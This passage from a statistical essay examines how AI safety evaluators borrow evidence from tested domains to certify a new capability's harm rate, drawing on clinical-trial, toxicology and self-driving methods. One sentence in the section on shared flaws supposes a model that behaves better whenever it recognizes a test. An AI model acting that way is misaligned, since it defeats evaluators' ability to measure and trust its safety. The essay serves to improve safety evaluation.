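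The paper illustrates this with a trial of 40 children testing whether more than 20% respond to a drug. Of 40 adults already treated with it, 12 responded. Without borrowing, a positive result requires at least 13 children to respond, and the false positive rate is 4.3%. A fixed power prior, a robust mixture and a hierarchical model each lowered the requirement to 12 children, which raised the false positive rate to 8.8%. A power prior with an empirical Bayes weight lowered it to 11, which raised the rate to about 16%. To bring the false positive rate back under 5%, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues raised the posterior probability each method required from 95% to between 97% and 99%, and every method then needed 13 children again.

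The fictional evaluator's case is even more extreme. With 300 prompts, the strictest rule that can certify a domain without drawing lots is to certify only after a clean run, meaning one with no harms. This rule falsely certifies a domain at the threshold 41% of the time, and allowing one harm would raise that to 77%. To hold the rate to 5%, the evaluator would have to refuse every domain or certify only 12% of clean runs, chosen by lot. Under the lottery, a domain with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 9% of the time, and no use of the source data could improve on that within the 5% limit. An evaluator who ignored the sources, began with a flat prior and tolerated a 41% chance of exceeding the threshold would make the same decisions as one who borrowed from source C.

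Borrowing can help a little more in trials that have their own control group. Kopp-Schneider (2025), in *Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions*, gives an example in which borrowing outside controls raises power without raising the false positive rate, provided the old and new controls are similar enough, but nobody knows beforehand whether they are. At the least favorable difference between them, the false positive rate rises from 2.5% to 4.7%. A test without borrowing would have 78% power at a 2.5% false positive rate and 86% at 4.7%, and borrowing typically does slightly worse than the 4.7% test.

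Two earlier papers doubted that the data could be used to determine how much to borrow. Galwey (2016), in *Supplementation of a clinical trial by historical control data*, argued that comparing old and new results gives only a poor estimate of how biased the old results might be, so a statistician may gain little or nothing from dynamic borrowing without a strong assumption about the bias. Galwey recommended comparing the consequences of a range of assumptions, and found with trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, that different assumptions could lead to very different conclusions.

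Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, reached a similar conclusion about hierarchical models. In their simulations of cancer trials with several patient groups, the outcomes held too little information to show whether borrowing was appropriate. They thought simple pooling might still be useful when there was strong reason to expect similar results in every group. If that expectation is wrong, the estimate is most distorted for the group that differs from the rest. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) explains that a hierarchical model can pull such a group too far towards the common average, so that an ineffective drug looks effective there. In the same way, borrowing from safe domains can make a risky new domain look safe.

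### Averaging over plausible rates

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argue for giving up strict control of the false positive rate rather than giving up borrowing. A trial has one true response rate, and if the outside information about it is reliable, borrowing makes a wrong decision less likely. Judging a method by its worst case gives full weight to possibilities that may be far-fetched.

Best, Ajimi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the classical type I error*, propose averaging the false positive rate over a design prior, a distribution of plausible true values that can differ from the prior used to analyze the results. Yang, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics*, prove that this average never exceeds the worst-case rate. They also examine the probability of an incorrect decision, the share of declared successes that are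 wrong.

Both measures are easy to calculate for the evaluator. If new domains' rates follow a Beta(1, b) distribution, the average chance that an unsafe domain passes after n clean prompts is

(1 − t)ⁿ × b/(b + n),

where t is the threshold. The first factor is the worst case, 41% for 300 prompts. The second is the probability of a clean run under Beta(1, b). The share of certificates that are wrong is (1 − t)^(b+n). The table applies the same rule, to certify after 300 clean prompts, to four assumptions about new domains.

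| Assumed rates of new domains | Share that are unsafe | Unsafe domains that pass | Certificates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 999) | 5% | 31% | 2% |
| Half Beta(1, 999), half Beta(1, 99) | 40% | 11% | 9% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 74% | 10% | 30% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 99.7% | 0.1% | 40% |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. Under the uniform distribution, only about one unsafe domain in 700 passes, because most have implausibly high rates, such as 50%, that 300 prompts would easily expose. But safe domains are so rare under this distribution that 40% of the certificates are wrong. An evaluator who reported only the average error could make almost any rule look safe by including enough obviously unsafe domains in the average.

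The share of certificates that are wrong is closer to what a user of the model wants to know. Yang, Wang and Yuan prove that this share can't exceed the chance that the rule tolerates, here 5%, if the analysis prior and the design prior are the same. The guarantee fails when the analysis prior is too optimistic. Beta(1, 999) implies that only 5% of new domains are unsafe. If half were actually unsafe, and rates on each side of the threshold were distributed as that prior assumes, 28% of the certificates would be wrong. Similarly, in medicine, if only one candidate drug in ten works, 18% of declared successes are false when trials have 80% power and an average false positive rate of 2%.

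The choice of which error rate to limit can change a trial's result from failure to success. Yang, Wang and Yuan reanalyzed a 706-patient trial that compared two ways of reopening blocked heart arteries after a severe heart attack. The simpler procedure had a 96.5% probability of being better, just short of the 97.5% needed to keep the false positive rate at 2.5%. When they instead limited the share of declared successes that are wrong to 2.5%, using priors from a registry of 161 patients, the required probability fell to about 81% and the trial succeeded. That rule had a false positive rate of 21.8%.

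Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"*, also question whether error rates under fixed conditions suit a Bayesian analysis that uses an informative prior. If the main worry is a wrong assumption, they suggest changing the model of how the data arise. That is reasonable advice, but for a new AI capability the disputed assumption is how often new domains are much riskier than old ones. To average the error, the evaluator has to assume an answer, and 300 clean prompts can do little to correct a wrong assumption.

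### When missing a harm costs more than a false alarm

A more modest defense of borrowing is that designers can accept a higher error rate but limit it in advance. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that borrows fully until doing so would push the false positive rate past a cap the designers choose. Without a cap, borrowing a fixed amount of control data can push the false positive rate almost to 100% if the old and new controls differ enough.

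Some trial designers already openly accept a higher risk of error. The planners of Tigris, a sepsis trial, used an earlier trial to form a favorable prior. They acknowledge in *Bayesian methods* that if the treatment has no effect, they have more than a 5% chance of declaring a benefit, and that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) leaves regulators to decide case by case how much extra error to allow, depending mainly on their confidence in the prior.

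A cap on the false positive rate can also force planners to use a prior that contradicts their beliefs. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (Zhang, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2026) discusses a study to support a drug's approval in China after a global trial that had included no Chinese patients. The planners thought the global results were highly relevant. But to keep the false positive rate at 20%, they had to limit the weight on those results to 30%, as if they thought the drug would probably work differently in China.

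If the fictional evaluator can accept a 20% false certification rate at the threshold, 536 clean prompts are enough. A 10% cap requires 767 and a 5% cap requires 998. These numbers don't depend on the results from the source domains. Those results may justify choosing 20% over 5%, but the person who relies on the certificate can see how much extra risk that choice involves.

How much extra risk is worth taking depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Calderazzo and colleagues note that a decision threshold implies a ratio between them. Certifying is the better choice if

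chance of being unsafe < cost of refusing a safe domain / (cost of refusing a safe domain + cost of certifying an unsafe one).

A 5% threshold therefore implies that a false certification is 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. With the Beta(1, 999) prior, certifying after a clean run is justified if a false certification is up to about 49 times as bad. This limit falls to about 15 times with the five-source forecast, 10 times with the Beta(1, 99) mixture and 1.5 times with a flat prior.

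A needless refusal to certify usually delays the developer, requires more testing, and deprives users of the capability's benefits in the meantime. A false certification can expose many people to harm before anyone notices. If an evaluator judged a false certification to be 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold would be 1%, and even with the Beta(1, 999) prior the domain would need 534 clean prompts. The case for tolerating more error is stronger in rare diseases than in AI testing, because there may be no more patients to study, whereas an evaluator can often write more prompts.

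A false certification also does more harm when the domain's harm rate is higher. One way to measure this risk is to multiply the harm rate p by the chance that the domain passes a test requiring n clean prompts, which gives an expected harm of p(1 − p)ⁿ. Much riskier domains rarely pass and much safer ones do little harm, so the expected harm peaks in between, at p = 1/(n + 1). With 300 clean prompts, the peak is at a rate of 0.33%, just above the evaluator's threshold. The expected harm there is about 1,220 harmful responses per million requests, averaged over domains that pass and domains that don't. With 998 clean prompts, the expected harm from an unsafe domain is at most 150 per million.

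### Historical controls in cancer studies on rats

Toxicologists also face low event rates, but for them a false positive means declaring a harmless chemical dangerous. They can therefore accept somewhat more false positives in return for a better chance of catching a real hazard. In a typical carcinogenicity study, they give several groups of about 50 rats different doses of a chemical for two years and compare the rats' tumors with those of an untreated group. Borrowing control data from earlier studies could reduce the number of animals needed.

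In *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues simulated such studies, aiming for a 5% chance of any false alarm. When 1% of untreated animals developed the tumor and the control group had 50 animals, every borrowing method exceeded this target, even though the old and new controls had the same underlying rate. With higher tumor rates, robust mixtures came close to the target. In most scenarios, they also provided about as much power with 10 control animals as 50 provided without borrowing.

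The false alarm rate rose when the current control animals had a higher tumor rate than the earlier ones, because the borrowed data made the normal rate look too low and harmless doses look dangerous. When the current rate was 1.5 times the historical one, the robust mixtures had false alarm rates of up to about 30%. With pooling or a prior without the robust component, the false alarm rate could approach 100% if the difference was large enough. The simulations didn't include the opposite shift, in which earlier control animals have a higher tumor rate than current ones. That shift would be the closer parallel to false certification, because borrowing would make the normal rate look too high and could hide a real hazard.

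Menssen and colleagues also analyzed 18 real studies, with 247 thyroid tumors of one type among 8,225 rats. For each study, they borrowed the control groups of the other 17. In one study, 4 of 50 untreated rats and 4 of 50 rats in a treated group had the tumor, so there was no sign of an effect. Yet complete pooling gave a statistically significant estimate that treatment had more than tripled the risk. Pooling only the controls that didn't differ significantly from the current ones raised the estimate to almost four times the risk. The Bayesian methods avoided this error and flagged the same single study as the analyses without borrowing.

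The Bayesian methods were much less stable when the researchers shrank each control group to 10 rats. If none of the 10 had a tumor, all the borrowing methods flagged three studies, while the methods without borrowing flagged none. If one did, the robust methods flagged only one study. A single rat therefore changed the robust methods' results for two chemicals, much as a single harm in 300 prompts changes the evaluator's conclusion.

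These comparisons cover one tumor type, but a full study examines 40 to 50 organs and tissues. An evaluator who tests many capabilities has a similar problem. If ten new domains each had a true harm rate of 0.3%, and the evaluator certified each domain after 300 clean prompts, the chance of at least one false certification would be 99.5%.

### Sources chosen because they looked safe

An evaluator who chooses sources after seeing their results can certify the new domain through that choice alone. With all five sources, and with the average and spread treated as known, the MAP forecast gave a 17% chance before any tests that the new domain's rate exceeds 0.3%. If the evaluator leaves out source E, perhaps because it seems unusual, the chance falls to 4.2%, which is low enough to certify the domain without testing it. With only A, B and C, it falls to 0.13%. Dropping the riskier sources reduces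 both the average rate and the estimated spread, so the forecast becomes lower and narrower.

Choosing a source domain for its clean record can mislead even when all the sources are equally risky. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts in each of ten domains, and each domain has a true harm rate of 0.4%. A given domain has only a 1.8% chance of showing no harm, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 17%. That domain would have an upper bound of just under 0.3%, which is below its true rate, and an evaluator who borrowed from it because of its clean record would be relying on luck. If the report left out the other nine domains, readers could not tell that this had happened.

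This can happen without anyone cheating. Developers may publish results for the domains they have worked hardest to fix, and a method that weights each source by its agreement with a run with no observed harms will automatically favor the safest ones. It is better to choose sources using what the evaluator knows about each domain apart from its harm count. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (Yuan, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to side effects in drug trials. Its prior favors grouping patients with similar characteristics, such as treatment, dose and age, and gives the most weight to the characteristic that experts consider most predictive of side effects. The event counts still influence the final groups, but a low count alone isn't a reason to expect two groups to match.

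### Several sources with one flaw

Five sources may agree because they share a mistake, even though together they seem more trustworthy than one. The same team may have written all the prompts, or one judge may have missed the same kind of harm in all five. A model that behaved better whenever it recognized a test would look safe in every domain.

Suppose the measured log-odds in source j are

yⱼ = θⱼ + c + sampling error,

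where c is an error common to all the sources. Subtracting one source from another cancels c, so it has no effect on the estimated spread, σ. The sources would look just as consistent with the error as without it. If the evaluator thinks c could vary around zero with a standard deviation of ω, the variance of the forecast from J sources becomes

σ² + (σ² + s²)/J + ω².

Neither more prompts nor more sources can reduce ω².

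If the testers used only polite, direct requests, and ordinary users would provoke three times as many harms, the five true rates would run from 0.06% to 1.5%. The typical rate would be 0.3%, exactly at the threshold. Before any tests, the new domain's chance of exceeding the threshold would be 50%, not the 17% the evaluator calculated. If the evaluator tested the new domain in the same way and saw a clean run, the calculation would give 5.6%, but the true chance would be about 35%. Even if the new domain's tests were free of this flaw, the true chance after a clean run would be about 19%, not 5.6%, because the calculation would still use counts from the other five domains that were three times too low.

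In their slides *Historical controls think cluster not parallel*, Senn, Collignon and Schritz warn that people tend to believe the truth is in the data, when sometimes it isn't, and "the danger is we will find it anyway". They stress the number of earlier trials over the number of patients in them, and the same logic applies to testing teams. If one team tests five domains with the same methods, the results provide only one example of how far a team's methods might be off.

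## Designing and reporting an evaluation that borrows

An evaluator who has already seen the new results can usually find a choice of sources, prior, weight and stopping point that makes the domain pass. The main safeguard is to fix those choices beforehand, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks drug companies to do in its non-binding 2026 draft guidance. The guidance covers medicines, but most of what the FDA asks about borrowed data also applies to AI testing. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) stresses that the FDA, besides permitting Bayesian methods, asks companies to justify their success criteria and priors and to work out in advance how the design will perform.

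The FDA has already approved a product partly on borrowed evidence. The main analysis of a late-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* gut infections, included data from an earlier trial of the same product. An evaluator who borrows from tests of an AI's medical advice to assess its computer use has to account for much larger differences than those between two trials of one product.

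### Defining the harm and choosing sources

The evaluator first writes down what counts as one test and what counts as harm. For computer use, a test might be a whole task, and harm might include deleting files the user wanted to keep. The evaluator must also specify the scoring rule, the judge, the model version and its settings, and the population of prompts. The evaluator then draws the test prompts at random from that population.

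Old and new results should measure the same thing. If they don't, the FDA suggests reanalyzing the old data with the method planned for the new trial. In an AI evaluation, this can be done by rescoring stored responses from the source domains with the new judge. Rescoring can't correct for testers who tried harder in one domain than another, or for old responses that came from an earlier version of the model.

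The FDA also wants companies to set their rules for including sources before they search for any, and to explain each exclusion. It says that choosing the borrowing method before seeing the earlier trials' results can sometimes help. AI evaluators often know the source results already, but a colleague who doesn't know them can choose sources from descriptions of the domains. This would stop the fictional evaluator from dropping source E because of its 50 harms.

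### What the prior is worth

Suppose the colleague picks only source C, and the evaluator uses the earlier equal mixture of Beta(1, 999) and Beta(1, 99), where the first component counts source C's prompts at a tenth of their full weight. Certification would take about 450 clean prompts, so the evaluator plans 500 to leave a margin.

The prior effective sample size is the number of new-domain tests that the borrowed information is equivalent to. For a beta prior, it is usually calculated as *a* + *b*. For a power prior, Chen and colleagues approximate it as the number of old observations multiplied by the power. By either calculation, a tenth of source C is equivalent to about 1,000 prompts, which is why it could certify the new domain without any tests. The FDA describes the same problem in trials for children, where adult results used at full weight would often meet the success criteria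 before any child took part.

A mixture prior has no single effective sample size, because the amount it borrows depends on the results. The FDA therefore asks for it across the range of plausible outcomes, and again after the trial. One way to calculate it is to count the extra prompts with no harmful response that an evaluator with a flat prior would need to reach the same upper bound. The table shows the result for 300 new prompts.

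| Prior | Worth after 0 harms | Worth after 3 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Source C alone | 1,000 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
| Source C mixed with a uniform prior | 980 | 120 |
| Source C mixed with Beta(1, 99) | 420 | 100 |

This measure also shows when a prior that looks weak is actually strong. In the contrast-agent example, the prior was worth 28 patients by the usual count but about 2,500 when judged by its effect on the upper bound. A report should give both figures.

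### Fixing one belief instead of a whole prior

An evaluator can sometimes defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the new domain's harm rate is at most 0.1%, but not the exact shape of a prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the statement. The evaluator considers every prior consistent with it and reports the worst resulting conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the approach for software safety assessments.

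After a clean run, the worst prior is easy to find. It puts the 90% at exactly 0.1%, the rate within the allowed range at which a clean run is least likely. It puts the other 10% just above 0.3%, because a domain there is unsafe but still has a good chance of a clean run. After n clean prompts, the chance that the rate exceeds the threshold is then

0.1 × 0.997ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.997ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.999ⁿ).

For 300 prompts this is 5.7%, so the domain narrowly fails. It takes 373 clean prompts to bring the chance down to 5%.

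Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that a prior with only two possible harm rates is the most pessimistic reading of what the assessor believes, rather than a literal belief. They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and set of results. In the evaluator's case, after a single harm, the worst prior is one that puts the 90% at a rate of exactly zero. The harm rules out that rate, so the worst-case chance that the domain is unsafe rises to 100%. To learn anything useful after a harm, the evaluator would need a second belief, such as a limit on how probable near-zero rates are.

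The 90% starting confidence also needs justification, and the five fictional sources don't support it. Their forecast centers on 0.1%, so it gives only 50% confidence that a new domain's rate is at or below that figure. Starting from 50%, the worst case requires 1,470 clean prompts, more than the 998 needed without borrowing. A flat prior makes certification easier because it puts most of its probability on high rates that a clean run quickly rules out, whereas the worst case puts all the unsafe probability next to the threshold.

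The evaluator could add a second belief from the forecast, a 17% chance that the rate is above 0.3%. With that belief added, the worst case after 300 clean prompts is about 12%, compared with 5.6% for the full forecast, and certification takes nearly 900 clean prompts. Salako and Muhammad show that the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the assessor adds more detail. The gap between 12% and 5.6% therefore measures how much the result depends on the forecast's smooth bell shape, which data from five domains can't establish.

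Researchers have also applied the method to self-driving cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that proving accidents are rare enough by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that prior knowledge can help a lot if the car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety.

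In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao borrow evidence from a car's failure-free winter driving to help assess it in summer. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that the chance of failure per driving scenario is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and that the benefit of more winter driving levels off.

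Their confidence figures look too high, though. With 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, they report at least 90% confidence that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but a prior can meet all their stated conditions and give only about 85%.

Summer is also an easier setting than winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support their 90% with an example in which difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. An evaluator moving from medical advice to computer use would struggle to make the same argument, because longer tasks and less safety training both suggest that the new domain is worse.

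### Simulating false certification

Before testing, the evaluator should find out how often the planned rule would certify an unsafe domain. Murasaki and colleagues describe the usual steps: draw a true value from a distribution, generate results from it, analyze them with the planned prior, and repeat many times. The FDA recommends drawing true values from several plausible distributions, including pessimistic ones, and comparing the plan with simpler designs.

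If the prompts are independent and the judge is perfect, a domain with harm rate p passes with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, so no simulation is needed. Real tests usually don't meet these conditions, so the table adds two problems from earlier examples: prompts in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, and a judge that catches only 63.5% of harmful responses.

| True harm rate | Independent prompts, perfect judge | Families of ten | Families of ten and the weaker judge |
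|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 70% | 78% |
| 0.3% | 22% | 35% | 47% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 17% | 29% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 3% | 8% |

Together, the two flaws more than double the false certification rate at the threshold. An evaluator who finds this out beforehand can still write more varied prompts or have people check more of the responses.

The evaluator could also average the error over unsafe rates that the source data make plausible, but this may give almost the same answer as the worst case. If source C counts at full strength, nearly all the probability it places above the 0.3% threshold lies just above it. The average chance that an unsafe domain passes after 300 clean prompts is then 39%, compared with 41% at the threshold. Murasaki and colleagues found the same effect in clinical trials. When earlier data showed a large benefit, averaging barely relaxed the error limit, and borrowing didn't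 reduce the number of patients needed. Averaging over their alternative distribution did reduce that number, but allowed the ordinary false positive rate to exceed its target.

The FDA advises against using the false positive rate to measure how much a design borrows. One reason is that dynamic methods borrow less when the new results show little effect, which limits the extra false positives. That protection is missing when an evaluation finds no harm in the new domain.

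### Testing in two stages

Schmidli and colleagues, who introduced the robust MAP prior, proposed using it in two-stage trials. After the first stage, the planners check how well the new control patients agree with the earlier ones. If they agree, the borrowed data can replace many of the remaining controls. If they conflict, the prior loses influence and the planners assign more patients to the control group in the second stage.

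This works when the outcome is common enough for the first stage to reveal a conflict. With a rare harm, the same rule would call for more testing in the wrong cases. Suppose the evaluator wants as much information as 1,280 prompts would provide, and the prior mixes source C with a uniform component. If the first 300 prompts produce no harms, the borrowed data count as 980 prompts, so testing stops. If they produce three harms, the borrowed data count as only 120, so the evaluator runs another 860 prompts in a domain that already looks unsafe.

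A safer plan is to continue after a clean first stage and stop after a bad one. The fictional evaluator could run 300 prompts, then another 200 if the first 300 produced no harm. If the domain's harm rate is 0.5%, the second batch cuts the chance of certifying it from 22% to 8%. Three harms in the first stage would be a good reason to stop and fix the model. Without borrowing, certification would then take about 2,600 prompts with no further harm.

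The plan must also specify in advance what the evaluator will do after one harm. With the Beta(1, 99) mixture, the domain could still pass if the evaluator extended the test to about 1,020 prompts and saw no more harms. Allowing this extension raises the false certification rate at the threshold from 22% to 29%. If the developer changes the model in response to a harm, the earlier results came from a different model, so the count should start again, preferably with new prompts.

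Pilditch's safeguard for success rates below 1% also delays stopping. None of his nine main trial settings triggered it, because the lowest success rate among them was about 5%, so he tested it separately. He also recommends presenting prompts in random order, because a clean first stage is even weaker evidence if the easy prompts come first.

### Getting more from each prompt

Instead of borrowing, an evaluator can try to get more information from each prompt in the new domain. Importance sampling can estimate how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful response, whereas an ordinary test records only whether one response was harmful.

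Angell and colleagues, who used this method in their study of rewordings, sample answers from a less safe copy of the model and correct for the change:

estimated probability = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × chance of the answer from the original model / chance from the copy].

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the copy gives it once in five. Each time the copy gives the answer, it counts as 1/2,000 of a harm. In 500 tries, the copy would give it about 100 times, which produces the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably not give it in 500 tries.

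The correction works badly if the copy behaves too differently from the original, because a few answers then dominate the average. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models or let the copy write only the first few words. They use a tenth of the questions to find the best settings.

On 313 harmful questions, importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per question while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for estimating how often two of the five models flattered users or made things up in response to leading questions. The comparison left out questions for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about accuracy for the very rarest harms.

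For the fictional evaluator, knowing each prompt's exact probability of harm would be like repeating each prompt endlessly. By the earlier formula for repeats, 500 prompts would then give as much information as about 500/ρ independent tests, where ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, that is 1,000 tests, about the number needed without borrowing. The gain disappears if harm is concentrated in a few prompts. If 3 in every 1,000 prompts always cause harm and the rest never do, 22% of random sets of 500 will contain no harmful prompts, and sampling more responses to those 500 will not reveal the problem.

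The overall harm rate depends on the mix of queries users send, which importance sampling doesn't measure. The 313 questions all ask for something harmful, so their average isn't the harm rate among ordinary requests. If 1 request in 1,000 asks for something harmful and the model complies with 5% of those, such requests add 0.005 percentage points to the overall harm rate. If 1 in 10 does, they add 0.5 points. Angell and colleagues say it would be extremely valuable to model ordinary users' prompts and estimate harm over that distribution, but they leave this to future work.

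The method also needs access to the model's weights, which many outside evaluators don't have, and the judge's errors carry over into its results. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. They describe how it could extend to longer exchanges, which would require a simulated user. Their tests don't cover computer use, because it involves many steps.

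Some other methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs can fail by returning exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied very small models and outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the output often found none. The best of the other methods depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. A method that tended to overestimate could do best when underestimates were penalized heavily, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that such a method may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks.

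An evaluator who has the model's weights should try importance sampling before borrowing, because it adds evidence about the new domain itself and doesn't assume that computer use resembles medical advice. Borrowing is more useful to evaluators who don't have them, or whose tests are long tasks that importance sampling can't yet handle.

### Reporting the result

The FDA asks companies to report their results under other degrees of borrowing, report any conflict between the prior and the data, and supply the code. For an AI evaluation, the most important addition is the estimate without borrowing. If all 500 of the fictional evaluator's prompts are clean, the main figures are as follows.

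| Figure to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Upper bound without borrowing | 0.60% |
| Upper bound with borrowing | 0.28% |
| Chance that the rate exceeds 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Prior effective sample size, judged by the upper bound | 580 prompts |
| False certification rate at 0.3%, independent prompts and perfect judge | 22% |
| The same with related prompts and the weaker judge | 47% |
| Smallest starting weight on source C that still passes | 42% |
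| Chance of exceeding 0.3% if source D replaces source C | 8.9% (fails) |
| Confidence in a rate of at most 0.1% needed to pass in the worst case | 88% |

The domain passes, but more than half of the information behind the bound comes from source C. Replacing source C with source D would change the decision, and so would lowering the starting weight from 50% to 40%. A reader who thinks computer use has little in common with source C could reasonably choose 40% or less. Changing the average rate of the Beta(1, 99) component wouldn't change the decision, as long as its first parameter stays at 1. The report should print these tipping points beside the certificate, so that readers who disagree with the evaluator's assumptions can see whether their own would change the decision.
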